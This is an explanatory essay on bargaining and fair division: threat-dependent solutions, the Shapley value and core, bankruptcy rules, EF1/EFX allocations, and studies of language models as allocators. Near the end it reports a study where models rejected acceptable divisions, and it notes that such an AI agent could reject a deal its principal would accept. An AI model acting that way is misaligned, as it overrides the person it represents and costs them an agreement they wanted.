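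Diffractor blames the condition that nobody may lose by gaining an option. Kalai and Kalai defend the condition by arguing that an arbiter should not punish people for revealing more options, since revealing them helps the parties find the largest total. That is a good reason to reward Dina for finding a third place to sell hot dogs, but it doesn't apply to the complaint, which adds nothing to the total. Diffractor also points to the game of chicken, where gaining an option can hurt a player. Two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If we give that driver a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that they take turns.

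Diffractor's first repair is to count only fallbacks that each party would really choose, given what the other would do. If the complaint cost Dina even a dollar, she wouldn't file it once talks had failed, so the fallback would stay at (300, 100) and the split at 440 to 240. But many games have several such fallbacks, and the parties would need another rule to choose between them. A commenter suggested using whatever happens when talks break down, but noted that nobody observes this when talks succeed.

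### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), which averages what each party would get if it moved first and if it moved second.

If Carl moves first and commits to the beach, Dina would go there too and earn 100. He can pay her 20 to go to the airport instead, which leaves her with the same 100 and him with 580. If Dina moves first and commits to the beach, Carl would join her and earn 300. She can pay him 60 to go to the airport instead. He earns 240 there, so he still ends up with 300, and she keeps 140. Together they would earn more with Carl at the beach and Dina at the airport, so they switch to that plan, and Dina keeps her 140 while Carl takes the other 540. Averaged over the two orders, Carl gets 560 and Dina gets 120.

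The false complaint no longer helps Dina. If she moves first and files it, Carl's best response earns him 200 less, but the total also falls by 200, so she can still get only 140.

This protection reduces what Dina gets even when there is no complaint, from 240 under the coco value to 120 under the ROSE value. Threats that apply only if the other party resists also still work. Suppose Dina could arrange for Carl to sell nothing at the beach whenever she was there. When she moved first, he would go to the airport without being paid, and she would keep 200 instead of 140. Her ROSE value would rise from 120 to 150, while her coco value would rise from 240 to 320. The ROSE value therefore weakens this kind of threat but doesn't remove it. When the parties can't pay each other, a single bargaining problem can also have several ROSE solutions.

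Suppose a baker has baked a loaf that he can either give to Alice or throw away, and she would pay 4 dollars for it. The coco value gives each of them 2 dollars. The ROSE value gives him nothing, because he has no use for the loaf and throwing it away would only hurt her. Most people would say that Dina is making a threat with her false complaint, but that a baker who refuses to give away bread is not. Separating the two cases requires a view about what Alice and Carl are entitled to before the bargaining starts.

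### Gauthier's proviso

The philosopher David Gauthier offered such a view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His proviso, adapted from John Locke, forbids people to improve their own position by worsening someone else's, unless they must do so to avoid ending up worse off themselves. Dina worsens Carl's position if she leaves him worse off than he would have been in her absence. Someone who pushes a man into a river therefore worsens his position, but a bystander who fails to pull him out does not.

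The baker may therefore hold out for a price, since Alice would have had no loaf without him. The proviso rules out Dina's complaint, because it would cost Carl 200 that he would not have lost without her. Ordinary competition is harder to classify. Without Dina, Carl would have had the whole beach and earned 600, so she costs him 300 just by selling there. The exception probably covers her, since she would have earned 200 at the beach without him and makes only 80 at the airport, but without that exception the proviso would count every competitor as an aggressor.

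The proviso also corrects for earlier wrongs. Suppose Ana's fallback of 20 comes from a lathe she stole from Ben last year, and that without the theft her fallback would be 0 and his would be 20. Correcting for the theft moves the disagreement point from (20, 0) to (0, 20), and the Nash solution from (70, 37.5) to about (46.7, 55). Gauthier had his own bargaining rule, which matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule when there are two people, but his proviso can set the disagreement point for any rule that needs one.

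Gauthier wanted to show that even self-interested people have reason to accept this. He imagined a society in which masters, tired of paying for coercion, offer to end it if their slaves will keep serving them voluntarily. Both sides would be better off. But once the coercion stops, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, because only the coercion made the bargain attractive. His argument works when the stronger side gives up its power. If the masters can resume the coercion whenever service slackens, the bargain may last a long time, and self-interest alone doesn't give them a reason to offer a better one.

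### Will the stronger party sign?

A mediator who leaves out Ana's leverage may propose a deal she won't sign, since she has a good outside option and will certainly reject any deal worth less to her than walking away. But this doesn't mean the split should start from her outside option.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky separated these two roles. If Ana earns 20 while the talks continue, waiting is easier for her, so 20 belongs in the disagreement point. If she gets the 20 only by leaving for good, her threat to leave isn't credible when staying would bring her 60. The outside option then only sets the minimum she will accept. A bench across town worth 20 leaves the agreement at (60, 45), while one worth 80 moves it to (80, 30) because Ben must match it.

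The objection therefore rules out fewer deals than it seems to. In the stolen lathe case, (46.7, 55) still gives Ana more than twice her real fallback of 20. If the lathe were worth 50 to her, she would refuse that deal, and the best deal Ben could get her to sign would be (50, 52.5). A mediator could propose it as the best available deal without calling it fair. Ana might also hold out for more than her floor, as Abreu and Pearce's model predicts, and Ben might adopt a policy of refusing unfair offers, which a later section examines.

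### Comparing the baselines

Suppose the present arrangement is worth 0 to both Ana and Ben, and she can rent the bench worth 20. The lease gives Ben first claim on the hours, so a court would leave him at 30 and Ana at 0. If they simply took alternate days, each would be at 30. Using each of these as the disagreement point, Nash's rule gives:

| Baseline | Disagreement point | Nash's choice |
|---|---|---|
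| Status quo | (0, 0) | (60, 45) |
| Best outside option | (20, 0) | (70, 37.5) |
| Legal default | (0, 30) | (40, 60) |
| Equal start (alternate days) | (30, 30) | (55, 48.75) |

Ana's gain ranges from 40 to 70, while switching from Nash's rule to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule at (0, 0) only raises it from 60 to 72.

The status quo is the easiest baseline to observe, but using it rewards whoever changed the situation before the talks began, as Ana did when she took the lathe. A mediator can learn from outside options what each party will accept. But these options also depend on wealth and luck, and Ana can exaggerate hers, a problem covered in a later section. If Ben can't afford to rent anywhere else, starting from outside options leaves him 7.5 units worse off because he is poor.

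An advantage of a legal default is that other people set it before this dispute arose. It excludes unlawful threats such as sabotage and false complaints, though Ana could still threaten Ben with an expensive lawsuit that she expects to lose. The law can also be unjust. Slavery was once legal, so a legal default can allow what Gauthier's proviso rules out.

An equal starting point keeps past wrongs and unequal luck out of the baseline, but the parties have to decide what to make equal. Alternate days give Ana and Ben the same number of days, but their matching scores of 30 don't show that the days are worth the same to both, because each score is on a separate scale. If Ana paid for most of the tools, she could also fairly object to a baseline that treats them as common property.

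Whichever baseline the mediator starts from, the proposal has to beat both parties' real fallbacks. All four resulting proposals do, since Ana gets at least 40, compared with 20 elsewhere, and Ben gets at least 37.5, compared with 30 in court. The mediator therefore has to choose a baseline on other grounds. If Ana and Ben both signed the lease freely, the legal default is the strongest choice, because they accepted Ben's priority before either had anything to gain by disputing it. If Ana never agreed to the lease, alternate days would be easier to justify to her.

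## How should a gain be shared among many contributors?

Under the coco value, the hot-dog vendors Carl and Dina shared their 280-dollar surplus equally, getting 140 dollars each. Proportional sharing would divide the surplus in the ratio of what they earn without a deal, 300 to 100, so Carl would get 210 dollars and Dina 70, for totals of 510 and 170.

The argument for equal sharing is that neither vendor could have produced any of the 280 surplus without the other. Proportional sharing treats their separate earnings as stakes in the venture and pays the same return, 70 cents, on every dollar. Proportional sharing also doesn't depend on how we count the participants. If Carl's stall belonged to three partners who each earned 100, equal sharing among four people would give the partners 210 of the surplus instead of 140, while proportional sharing would still give them 210. But if Dina could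 earn nothing without Carl, proportional sharing would give her none of the surplus, however much the surplus depended on her.

Axioms don't settle the choice between equal and proportional sharing. *Equal or proportional division of a surplus, and other methods* (1987) characterises both methods with the same four axioms. One of these, path independence, covers a surplus that arrives in instalments. Dividing the first instalment and counting it as income before dividing the second must give the same result as dividing everything at once. Both methods satisfy this axiom. Under proportional sharing, half the surplus would take Carl and Dina to 405 and 135, which is still three to one, so the second half would be divided in the same proportion. Moulin (2013) says in *Equal versus proportional sharing* that even these simplest models have no obvious answer.

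### What each group could make

Both methods use only what people earn separately. With three or more people, what smaller groups could earn also matters. Suppose Eva owns a fishing boat. In a season she could make $60,000 with Finn as crew, $48,000 with Gita, or $90,000 with both. Eva makes nothing without a crew, and Finn and Gita make nothing without the boat.

A coalition is any group of participants, and its value is the total it can make without help from the others. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, points out that the basic model also assumes outsiders can't stop a coalition from getting its value, so the model leaves out threats like Dina's false complaint.

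The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the 90 in 1953. Imagine that the three people join the venture one at a time, and that each takes whatever their arrival adds. The result depends on the order, so we average over all six:

| Order of arrival | Eva | Finn | Gita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva, Finn, Gita | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Eva, Gita, Finn | 0 | 42 | 48 |
| Finn, Eva, Gita | 60 | 0 | 30 |
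| Finn, Gita, Eva | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Gita, Eva, Finn | 48 | 42 | 0 |
| Gita, Finn, Eva | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **48** | **24** | **18** |

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four axioms:

1. Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole group.
2. Symmetry: two people who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
3. Dummy: someone who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
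4. Additivity: if the same people run two separate ventures, each person's share of the combined venture is the sum of their shares in the two.

The proof splits the venture into simpler ones. Eva and Finn produce 60 together, and Eva and Gita produce 48. These add up to 108, but all three together produce only 90, so the third piece is a correction of −18 shared by all three. Within each piece, everyone involved is equally necessary and everyone else adds nothing, so the first three axioms force an equal split among those involved. Additivity lets us add up each person's shares, so Eva gets 30 + 24 − 6 = 48, Finn gets 30 − 6 = 24, and Gita gets 24 − 6 = 18. Any other set of coalition values can be split in the same way.

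The argument relies heavily on additivity, which Serrano considers a mathematical convenience and the axiom with the least moral content. In 1985 the economist Peyton Young showed that we can drop additivity and the dummy axiom if we instead require that a person's share depend only on what they add to each coalition. This requirement makes it easier to see the moral idea that people should get more if they contribute more to the groups they could join.

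The method needs a value for every possible coalition, though. Ten people can form 1,023 coalitions, and most of these will never exist, so their values are guesses that the participants can dispute.

### Could some of them do better by leaving?

Eva and Finn can make 60 without Gita. If together they got less than that, they would have a reason to drop her. The core is the set of divisions that give no coalition such a reason. Here it contains every division of the 90 in which nobody gets a negative amount, Finn gets at most 42 and Gita gets at most 30. Each limit is the amount that crew member adds to what the other two can make.

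The Shapley value is in the core, since Eva and Finn together get 72 and Eva and Gita together get 66. But an equal split of 30 each is also in the core, as is (90, 0, 0), which gives Eva everything. The core can therefore be used to rule out some proposals, but not to decide among the rest.

The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, selects a single division. A coalition's margin is what its members receive minus what they could make on their own. The nucleolus makes the smallest margin as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Gita's margin is her share, while Eva and Finn's is 30 minus her share, so the smaller of the two is largest when she gets 15. By the same reasoning, Finn gets 21, half of his limit of 42, and Eva gets the remaining 54. When the core contains any divisions, the nucleolus is one of them. It is a good choice for a group mainly worried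 about breaking up, though its definition doesn't take into account what anyone deserves.

### When one worker is enough

Now suppose the boat needs only one crew member, either Finn or Gita, and hiring both adds nothing to the season's profit, which we count as 1. The Shapley value gives Eva 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. The only division in the core gives Eva the whole profit, so the nucleolus does too.

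To see why, suppose Finn is to get 0.1. Eva could offer the job to Gita for 0.05 and both women would be better off, unless Gita was already getting that much. Finn could then offer to work for less, and the bidding stops only when neither Finn nor Gita gets anything. Using the core therefore means assuming that Finn and Gita compete freely, with no loyalty to each other and no cost of switching. They can form a coalition, but it has a value of zero because they can't fish without the boat, and that value doesn't reflect their power to refuse to work.

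If Finn and Gita formed a union that bound them to bargain as one, Eva would need its agreement, and every split between her and the union would then be in the core. The Shapley value would give the union half the gain, or 1/4 for each worker.

The core's answer is hard to read as a judgment about what each person deserves. If Gita moved away, Finn would do the same work, but his share could be anything from 0 to 1. The Shapley value reduces the effect of competition but doesn't remove it, since Finn's share would still rise from 1/6 to 1/2. It also gives both workers a share for being useful in some imagined order of arrival, although Eva would lose nothing if only one of them left. Both answers also rest on Eva's ownership of the boat, because a coalition's value depends on who owns what. Someone who thinks the boat should belong to all three will reject those values before any rule is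 applied to them.

Serrano presents the core as a prediction of what happens when groups can form freely, and the Shapley value as a recommendation. The core can be empty, in which case it gives no prediction. For example, when three people divide a total of 1 by majority vote, any two of them can take all of it. Every division leaves some pair with 2/3 or less, so some pair can always do better. The Shapley value gives each person 1/3.

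The Shapley value can also give surprising results in politics. In one of Serrano's examples, a parliament of 100 seats has two parties with 48 seats each and four parties with one seat each, and passing a law takes 51 votes. The Shapley value gives each large party 0.3 and each small party 0.1. A small party has about a fiftieth of a large party's seats but gets a third of its share, because the large parties compete for the small ones' votes. These shares are a reasonable measure of the parties' power but poorly reflect how many voters each one represents.

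### When there is too little to go round

Suppose an estate worth 200 owes 100, 200 and 300 to three creditors. Economists call this a claims problem. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, defines many rules for it, including these:

| Rule | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
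| Equal awards | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Talmud | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Random arrival | 33.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

Equal awards gives everyone the same amount, up to their full claim. Equal losses subtracts the same amount from every claim, but never more than the claim itself. The shortfall is 400, and a third of that is more than the smallest claim, so that creditor loses all 100 and the other two lose 150 each. Under random arrival, the creditors come to the estate in a random order, and each takes their full claim or whatever is left of the estate, whichever is less.

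The Talmud, a collection of Jewish law about two thousand years old, divides an estate of 200 into (50, 75, 75) but gives no general rule that explains the division. For the same three claims, it divides an estate of 100 equally and an estate of 300 in proportion to the claims, which makes the division of 200 look like a mistake. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, found a rule that gives all three divisions. They started from another passage, in which one person claims a whole garment and another claims half. The second person concedes half the garment, and the two claimants split the other half equally, so the first gets 3/4 and the second gets 1/4.

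The same principle works for any two of the creditors. Those with claims of 100 and 200 receive 125 between them. The first claims only 100 of this, so the second gets the uncontested 25 and they split the remaining 100 equally, which gives them 50 and 75. The creditors with claims of 200 and 300 receive 150 between them and each claims at least that much, so they get 75 each. Aumann and Maschler proved that every claims problem has exactly one division that follows this principle for every pair. This division is also the nucleolus, if we define a coalition's value as what remains after everyone else's claims are paid in full. With the same values, the Shapley value gives the same division as the random arrival rule.

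Proportional division treats every dollar of debt alike, whoever holds it, so it is hard to manipulate. Under equal awards, by contrast, the creditor owed 300 could split the claim among three friends and collect 120 instead of 66.7. The argument for equal awards is strongest when the estate is small, because the estate could never have paid the part of a claim that exceeds it. Nash's rule also gives equal awards here, because equal shares have the largest product. Equal losses makes sense if the claims are amounts that people already had and everyone should take the same cut, but it can leave whoever had least with nothing.

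The Talmudic rule treats awards and losses the same way, switching from one to the other when the estate reaches half the total debt. Aumann and Maschler suggest a psychological reason. A creditor who gets less than half writes off the debt and is glad to get anything, while one who gets more than half thinks about what is missing. They argue that it would be unjust to put creditors on different sides of that line. An old objection is that the two people holding the garment can't both be right, whereas the creditors' claims are all valid. The objection doesn't undermine the idea of conceding what you don't claim, but it makes it harder to explain to the creditor owed 300 why lending an extra 100 earned nothing.

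People's views on how to divide something depend on what the claims are for. Thomson describes a 2009 study by Bosmans and Schokkaert, who asked people to divide either the remains of a bankrupt firm among its investors or a pension fund among retirees. Their answers were closer to proportional for the firm and closer to equal for the pensions. In a 2006 study by Gächter and Riedl, proportional division did well when people judged which rule was best, but equal awards fitted better when they negotiated for their own money. A mediator who knows only the three claims and the estate therefore lacks information that most people consider relevant.

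### Harsanyi's general solution

The Shapley value requires payments between people, and Nash's rule for two people does not account for subgroups. Harsanyi's *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963) gives a solution that includes both as special cases.

His idea resembles the proof that split up Eva's venture. Every coalition gives each of its members a dividend, which can be negative, and a person's final utility is the sum of their dividends. Since utilities no longer share a unit, each person also gets a weight. All members of a coalition must have the same weighted dividend from it, and the final outcome must have the largest weighted total of utilities that the whole group can reach.

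For Ana and Ben, the weights are 3 and 4. Every point on their line has a weighted total of 360, the most they can reach. Splitting that total equally gives each a weighted gain of 180, which is 60 units for Ana and 45 for Ben, the same as Nash's choice. With money, all the weights are the same, so each coalition splits its dividend equally and the result is the Shapley value, provided outsiders can't affect what a coalition makes. The weights come from the trade-offs available to the group, so they don't show that Ben's units matter more than Ana's.

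When people outside a coalition can affect its payoff, threats matter again. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions* describes setting each coalition's payoff by imagining a conflict between it and the outsiders, in which each side tries to maximise its own total minus the other side's. For two people who can pay each other, this gives the coco value, so Dina would again profit from being able to file a false complaint.

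Harsanyi's solution isn't the only way to join the two theories. According to *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining*, Shapley and Guillermo Owen also built solutions that match Nash's for two people, and none of these solutions, including Harsanyi's, originally came with axioms. *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution* (Hart 1985) later supplied axioms for Harsanyi's. *Bargaining and Value* (Hart and Mas-Colell 1996) starts instead from a bargaining procedure in which a randomly chosen person proposes a division and, if anyone refuses, may have to leave with nothing. This procedure also leads to Nash's rule and the Shapley value in the special cases, but in general it leads to a different solution, which Michael Maschler and Owen had already proposed. So someone who accepts both special cases can still reject Harsanyi's general rule.

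### People who contribute little

Suppose Hugo runs a guesthouse by the harbour, and noise from Eva's boat costs him $20,000 a season in lost bookings. He adds nothing to any coalition, so under the dummy axiom he gets no share of the gain and bears the loss.

One could reply that the coalition values should include Hugo's loss, but including it requires a decision about his rights. If he can forbid the boat to dock, nobody can fish without him, and he becomes as necessary as Eva. The Shapley value then gives each of them about 23.2, after covering his loss. If he has only a right to compensation, he gets his 20 back and the others divide the remaining 70, with about 34.7 for Eva, 20.7 for Finn and 14.7 for Gita. So the same loss can leave him anywhere from 20 below his starting point, if the values leave it out, to 23.2 above it, if he can forbid docking. Compensation seems the most reasonable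 option, since it counts his loss as a cost of fishing without letting him charge for permission. Whether he should also have a say in the decision is a question for a later section.

Compensation doesn't help someone who has suffered no loss but badly needs a larger share. Suppose Gita has a sick child whose treatment costs 30. Her Shapley value is 18 whether or not the child is ill, because it measures only what she contributes. Meeting her needs may be a separate duty, but a mediator has to propose one division, and the core includes some that would cover the treatment. If Eva took 40, Finn 20 and Gita 30, no coalition could do better by leaving. If the treatment cost more than 30, though, Eva and Finn would earn more without Gita than by covering it, and they would need a reason other than their own income to keep her on the boat.

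## How can items that cannot be cut be divided fairly?

Eva, Finn and Gita could share their 90 in any proportion because they were dividing money. Heirs often have to divide houses and pianos instead. Suppose Ana and Ben inherit a cottage, a boat and a piano, and each spreads 100 points over the three items to show how much they want them:

| | Cottage | Boat | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 10 | 30 |
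| Ben | 45 | 35 | 20 |

We assume that values are additive, meaning that a share is worth the sum of its items' values. This would be wrong if, for example, the boat were worth more to whoever got the cottage.

A division is proportional if each of n people values their own share at 1/n of the total or more, so Ana and Ben each need at least 50 points. It is equitable if everyone gives their own share the same score. It is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share, as with the workshop tools.

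Every envy-free division is also proportional, because a share that you like at least as much as each of the others must be worth at least the average. A proportional division is always envy-free between two people, but not always among three. In an example from *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022), one of three people values four items at 10, 6, 6 and 8. If she gets the first item, she has exactly a third of the total value, but she envies anyone who gets both the second and third, which are worth 12 to her.

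Proportionality and envy-freeness don't require interpersonal comparisons, because each person judges the shares only by their own values. Equitability, however, compares Ana's score with Ben's. We could take equal scores to mean only that each person receives the same percentage of what the whole estate is worth to them, but we would still need a reason to think equal percentages are fair.

### Adjusted winner

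If Ana and Ben are willing to share an item, or to sell it and split the proceeds, they can use adjusted winner. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor described this procedure for two people in their 1996 book *Fair Division*. It has three steps:

1. Each item goes to whoever gave it more points. Ana gets the cottage and the piano, worth 90 to her, and Ben gets the boat, worth 35 to him.
2. Ana is ahead, so she starts handing items to Ben, beginning with the one that has the lowest ratio of her points to his. The ratio is 60/45 = 1.33 for the cottage and 30/20 = 1.5 for the piano, so she starts with the cottage.
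3. She stops when their scores are equal. If Ben gets a fraction f of the cottage, this happens when 90 − 60f = 35 + 45f, so f is 11/21, or about 52%.

Ana keeps the piano and 48% of the cottage, and she and Ben each score about 58.6 points, so the result is equitable. It is also envy-free, because both have more than 50 points, and efficient, because the order in step 2 ensures that Ana loses as few points as possible for each point Ben gains. They never have to split more than one item, however many there are.

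This is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice, since each person's maximum score is 100. If they split the cottage by Nash's rule instead, Ben would get only 36% of it, and Ana would score about 68.3 and Ben about 51.3.

Like the egalitarian rule, adjusted winner gives a different result if we double Ben's points. Their scores would then be equal when Ben had only 13% of the cottage. He would get 41 of his original points and would envy Ana. Ana and Ben also have to report their values honestly, which a later section examines.

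### Allowing a little envy

Suppose they refuse to share or sell anything. If the estate were a single item that both wanted, no division could be envy-free or proportional, because one of them would get nothing. They could toss a coin to give each an equal chance, but the loser would still envy the winner.

Economists therefore use weaker standards that allow some envy. A division is envy-free up to one item (EF1) if, whenever one person envies another, removing some single item from the envied share would end the envy. It is envy-free up to any item (EFX) if removing any single item from that share would end the envy, even the least valuable one. The removal is only hypothetical.

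Taking turns to pick items always produces an EF1 division. The person who picks first never envies the second, because she chooses before he does in each round. He may envy her, but not if we ignore her first pick, because he then chooses before she does in every round. The order still matters a great deal. If Ana starts, she gets the cottage and the piano, and she scores 90 to Ben's 35. If Ben starts, he gets the cottage and the boat, and he scores 80 to Ana's 30.

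These are all the divisions that give both of them something:

| Ana's share | Ben's share | Scores (Ana, Ben) | Nash product | Strongest standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | Boat, piano | 60, 55 | 3,300 | Envy-free |
| Cottage, piano | Boat | 90, 35 | 3,150 | EF1 |
| Piano | Cottage, boat | 30, 80 | 2,400 | EF1 |
| Boat, piano | Cottage | 40, 45 | 1,800 | EFX |
| Cottage, boat | Piano | 70, 20 | 1,400 | None |
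| Boat | Cottage, piano | 10, 65 | 650 | None |

In the second row, Ben values Ana's share at 65 and his own at 35. Removing the cottage would reduce her share to 20 in his eyes, so the division is EF1. Removing only the piano would leave it at 45, so the division is not EFX. EF1 is a weak guarantee here, because Ben's envy disappears only if we ignore the most valuable item in the estate.

The fourth row is EFX but wasteful, since both would be better off if they swapped shares. It also has the same 5-point gap between their scores as the first row, so a mediator who looked only at equality would have no reason to prefer the first.

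### Does an EFX division always exist?

An EFX division always exists for two people. Ana splits the items into two shares so that she would consider the division EFX whichever share she got, and Ben takes the share he prefers. Here she would put the cottage in one share and the boat and piano in the other, and he would take the boat and piano. Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn proved in 2020 that an EFX division also always exists for three people with additive values.

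When values aren't additive, three people may have no EFX division. Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Need Not Exist*, constructed a case with eight items whose uses overlap, much as a second camera adds little for someone who already has one. They first chose values for pairs of items so that only one pattern of division was EFX, with one share of four items and two shares of two. They then raised the value of certain sets of three items, so that someone with two items would envy the share of four even with one item removed from it, and checked that this change didn't create a new EFX division. They found the first counterexample by computer search, and later found one that people can verify by hand. They also proved that three people with seven items or fewer always have an EFX division.

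Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026) reported in December that this standard "cannot always be achieved". But for four or more people with additive values, the question was still open in November, according to *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (2026). That paper proves that a division always exists in which each person values their own share at least 0.647 times as much as anyone else's share with any one item removed. The best previous general guarantee was 0.618.

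More is known about chores, which people want to avoid. *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) shows that with four or more people, some sets of chores have no EFX division. Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations* lists the question for goods as unsolved, but describes the chores result as some evidence that a counterexample exists for goods too. A counterexample for four people would need at least ten goods, because Alkassar, Fouz and Mehlhorn proved in 2026 that an EFX division always exists for nine or fewer.

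The gap matters less in practice than in theory. Akrami and colleagues report that three people can always leave out at most one item and reach an exact EFX division of the rest, and that four people can do the same if their values are additive. A family could sell the leftover item and split the money.

A more serious problem is that EFX can force waste. Suppose two people both value a painting at 2. The first also values a lamp at 1 and a rug at 0, while the second values the lamp at 0 and the rug at 1. EFX rules out tossing a coin for the painting and giving each person the small item they want, though that seems sensible. The loser would have only 1 and would still envy the winner's painting after we removed the winner's small item. To satisfy EFX, one person must get only the painting and the other both small items, including one that is useless to them and that the painting's owner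 wants.

EFX and efficiency can be incompatible even when everyone puts a positive value on every item. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski, 2026) gives an example with four people and eight items in which none of the 65,536 possible divisions is both EFX and efficient.

### Maximising the product

Ioannis Caragiannis and five colleagues proved in 2016 that, with additive values, any division with the largest Nash product is both EF1 and efficient, so the two are always compatible. If not everyone can get something they value, the rule first maximises the number of people who do, then the product of those people's scores. In the example, it gives Ana the cottage and Ben the boat and piano, which happens to be fully envy-free. Giving Ana the piano as well would produce the largest total, 125, but leave Ben with 35.

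Efficiency is the easy part of the proof. If some other division helped one person and hurt nobody, its product would be larger.

If Ana has the cottage and boat and Ben has only the piano, their scores are 70 and 20, and the division is not EF1. Ben would value her share at 35 without the cottage and 45 without the boat, both more than his own 20. The boat is the item whose loss would lower Ana's score least relative to its value to Ben. Moving it to him lowers her score from 70 to 60 and raises his from 20 to 55, so the product of their scores rises from 1,400 to 3,300.

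The same move works whenever a division is not EF1. Let b be Ben's value for his own share and g his value for the item that moves. Ben would still envy Ana if that item were removed from her share, so he values her whole share at more than b + g. The item has the lowest ratio of her value to his among the items in her share, so it makes up no more of her score than it does of his value for her share, which is less than g/(b + g). She keeps more than b/(b + g) of her score, while his is multiplied by (b + g)/b, so the product of their scores rises. A division that already has the largest product must therefore be EF1.

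According to Amanatidis and colleagues, Yuen and Suksompong showed that among rules that maximise some function of people's scores, only this one always gives an efficient EF1 division.

The theorem doesn't guarantee EFX. In the painting example, the division with the largest product, 3, is the sensible one that EFX rules out. The theorem also depends on additive values. *When One Good Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that EF1 and efficiency can conflict when items add less value the more a person already has.

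Finding the largest product can be slow as well. Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish (2017), in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations*, note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case, and give a quicker way to find some efficient EF1 division. Families rarely need the quicker method because their cases are usually small. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) used real cases from Spliddit, a website that divides items by maximising the Nash product. More than 99% of those cases had at most five people and fifteen items.

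### Language models as allocators

Instead of running one of these procedures, Ana and Ben could ask a language model for a fair division. Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested this approach in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*. They took ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe, in which people had divided three to six items, sometimes with money, among a few recipients. They asked four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the fairest division, 100 times per problem.

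One problem had three recipients, 5 units of money and these values:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the item with their own number, the scores are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person raises their score to 45, equal to the others, but the third person still envies the first, whose item is worth 50 to them. Giving the money to the third person instead removes the envy but makes the scores 45, 40 and 50. Among the human respondents, 55.1% chose equal scores and 12.7% chose the envy-free division. GPT-4o chose equal scores in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never did.

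Across all ten problems, the most common kind of human answer (12.4%) gave everyone equal scores and met none of the other standards. GPT-4o's most common kind (20.4%) was efficient but met no fairness standard, and Llama's (30.8%) had the largest total.

These figures partly measure how well the models could search for a division. When Hosseini and Khanna instead gave the models a menu of four or five divisions, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Llama and Gemini almost never picked it. The models' explanations often described handing out items one by one to whoever valued them highly, which is a poor way to find equal scores. Newer models may search better, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of these tasks on 2026 models.

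Cookson and colleagues tested the same versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on thousands of random problems, usually with five people and fifteen items. On their EF1 measure, a score of 35% means that someone values their own share at 35% of another person's, even after the best item is removed from the other person's share. The models averaged 35%, 36% and 17% respectively, while maximising the Nash product always scores 100%. But the models reached 92% to 94% of the largest possible total value, compared with 86% for the Nash product.

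The set-up may have made the models look worse. The researchers told them to return only the answer, without reasoning, and people's points usually added up to different totals. A model that maximises the sum of everyone's points then favours whoever uses bigger numbers, and the models' EF1 scores fell as the totals grew further apart. When the researchers posed EF1 as an abstract mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness, this decline stopped for GPT-4o and Gemini but not for Claude.

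Cookson and colleagues suggest that a model could instead help set up the problem and leave the division to a conventional algorithm. For example, the model could detect that two items are substitutes or that someone has probably made a mistake in valuing the items. This would suit a mediator because Ana and Ben could check the result against a stated rule.

In a newer study, *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, each play one of four pirates dividing ten items and judge their own share. They compared the models' answers with those of 150 people. When the shares were proportional or close to it and everyone's items were visible, people accepted 86% of them and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. The models nearly always accepted envy-free divisions but were much less willing than people to accept EF1 ones. An AI agent this strict, bargaining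 for Ben, could reject a division he would have accepted, even when no envy-free division exists.

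## Should people's gains be added, multiplied or levelled?

The language models that gave each item to whoever valued it most produced a large total gain but left some people with very little. To decide whether that is a fault, we need a way to weigh one person's gain against another's. Suppose a health department must choose between two proposals that affect three groups of 33 people. One cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for people in the first group and by $101 for people in the other two. The other cuts it by $51 for everyone. We can write the proposals as (1, 101, 101) and (51, 51, 51).

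The unequal proposal has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the equal one has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201. The equal proposal also wins under the maximin rule, which picks the outcome whose smallest gain is largest. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) used proposals like these in *Intuitions of Compromise* to test which rule comes closest to people's judgments.

All three rules belong to one family. A number α, which can be zero or more, sets how heavily inequality counts against an outcome, and the rule picks the outcome with the largest W:

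W = (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / (1 − α), if α is not 1

W = log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log uₙ, if α is 1

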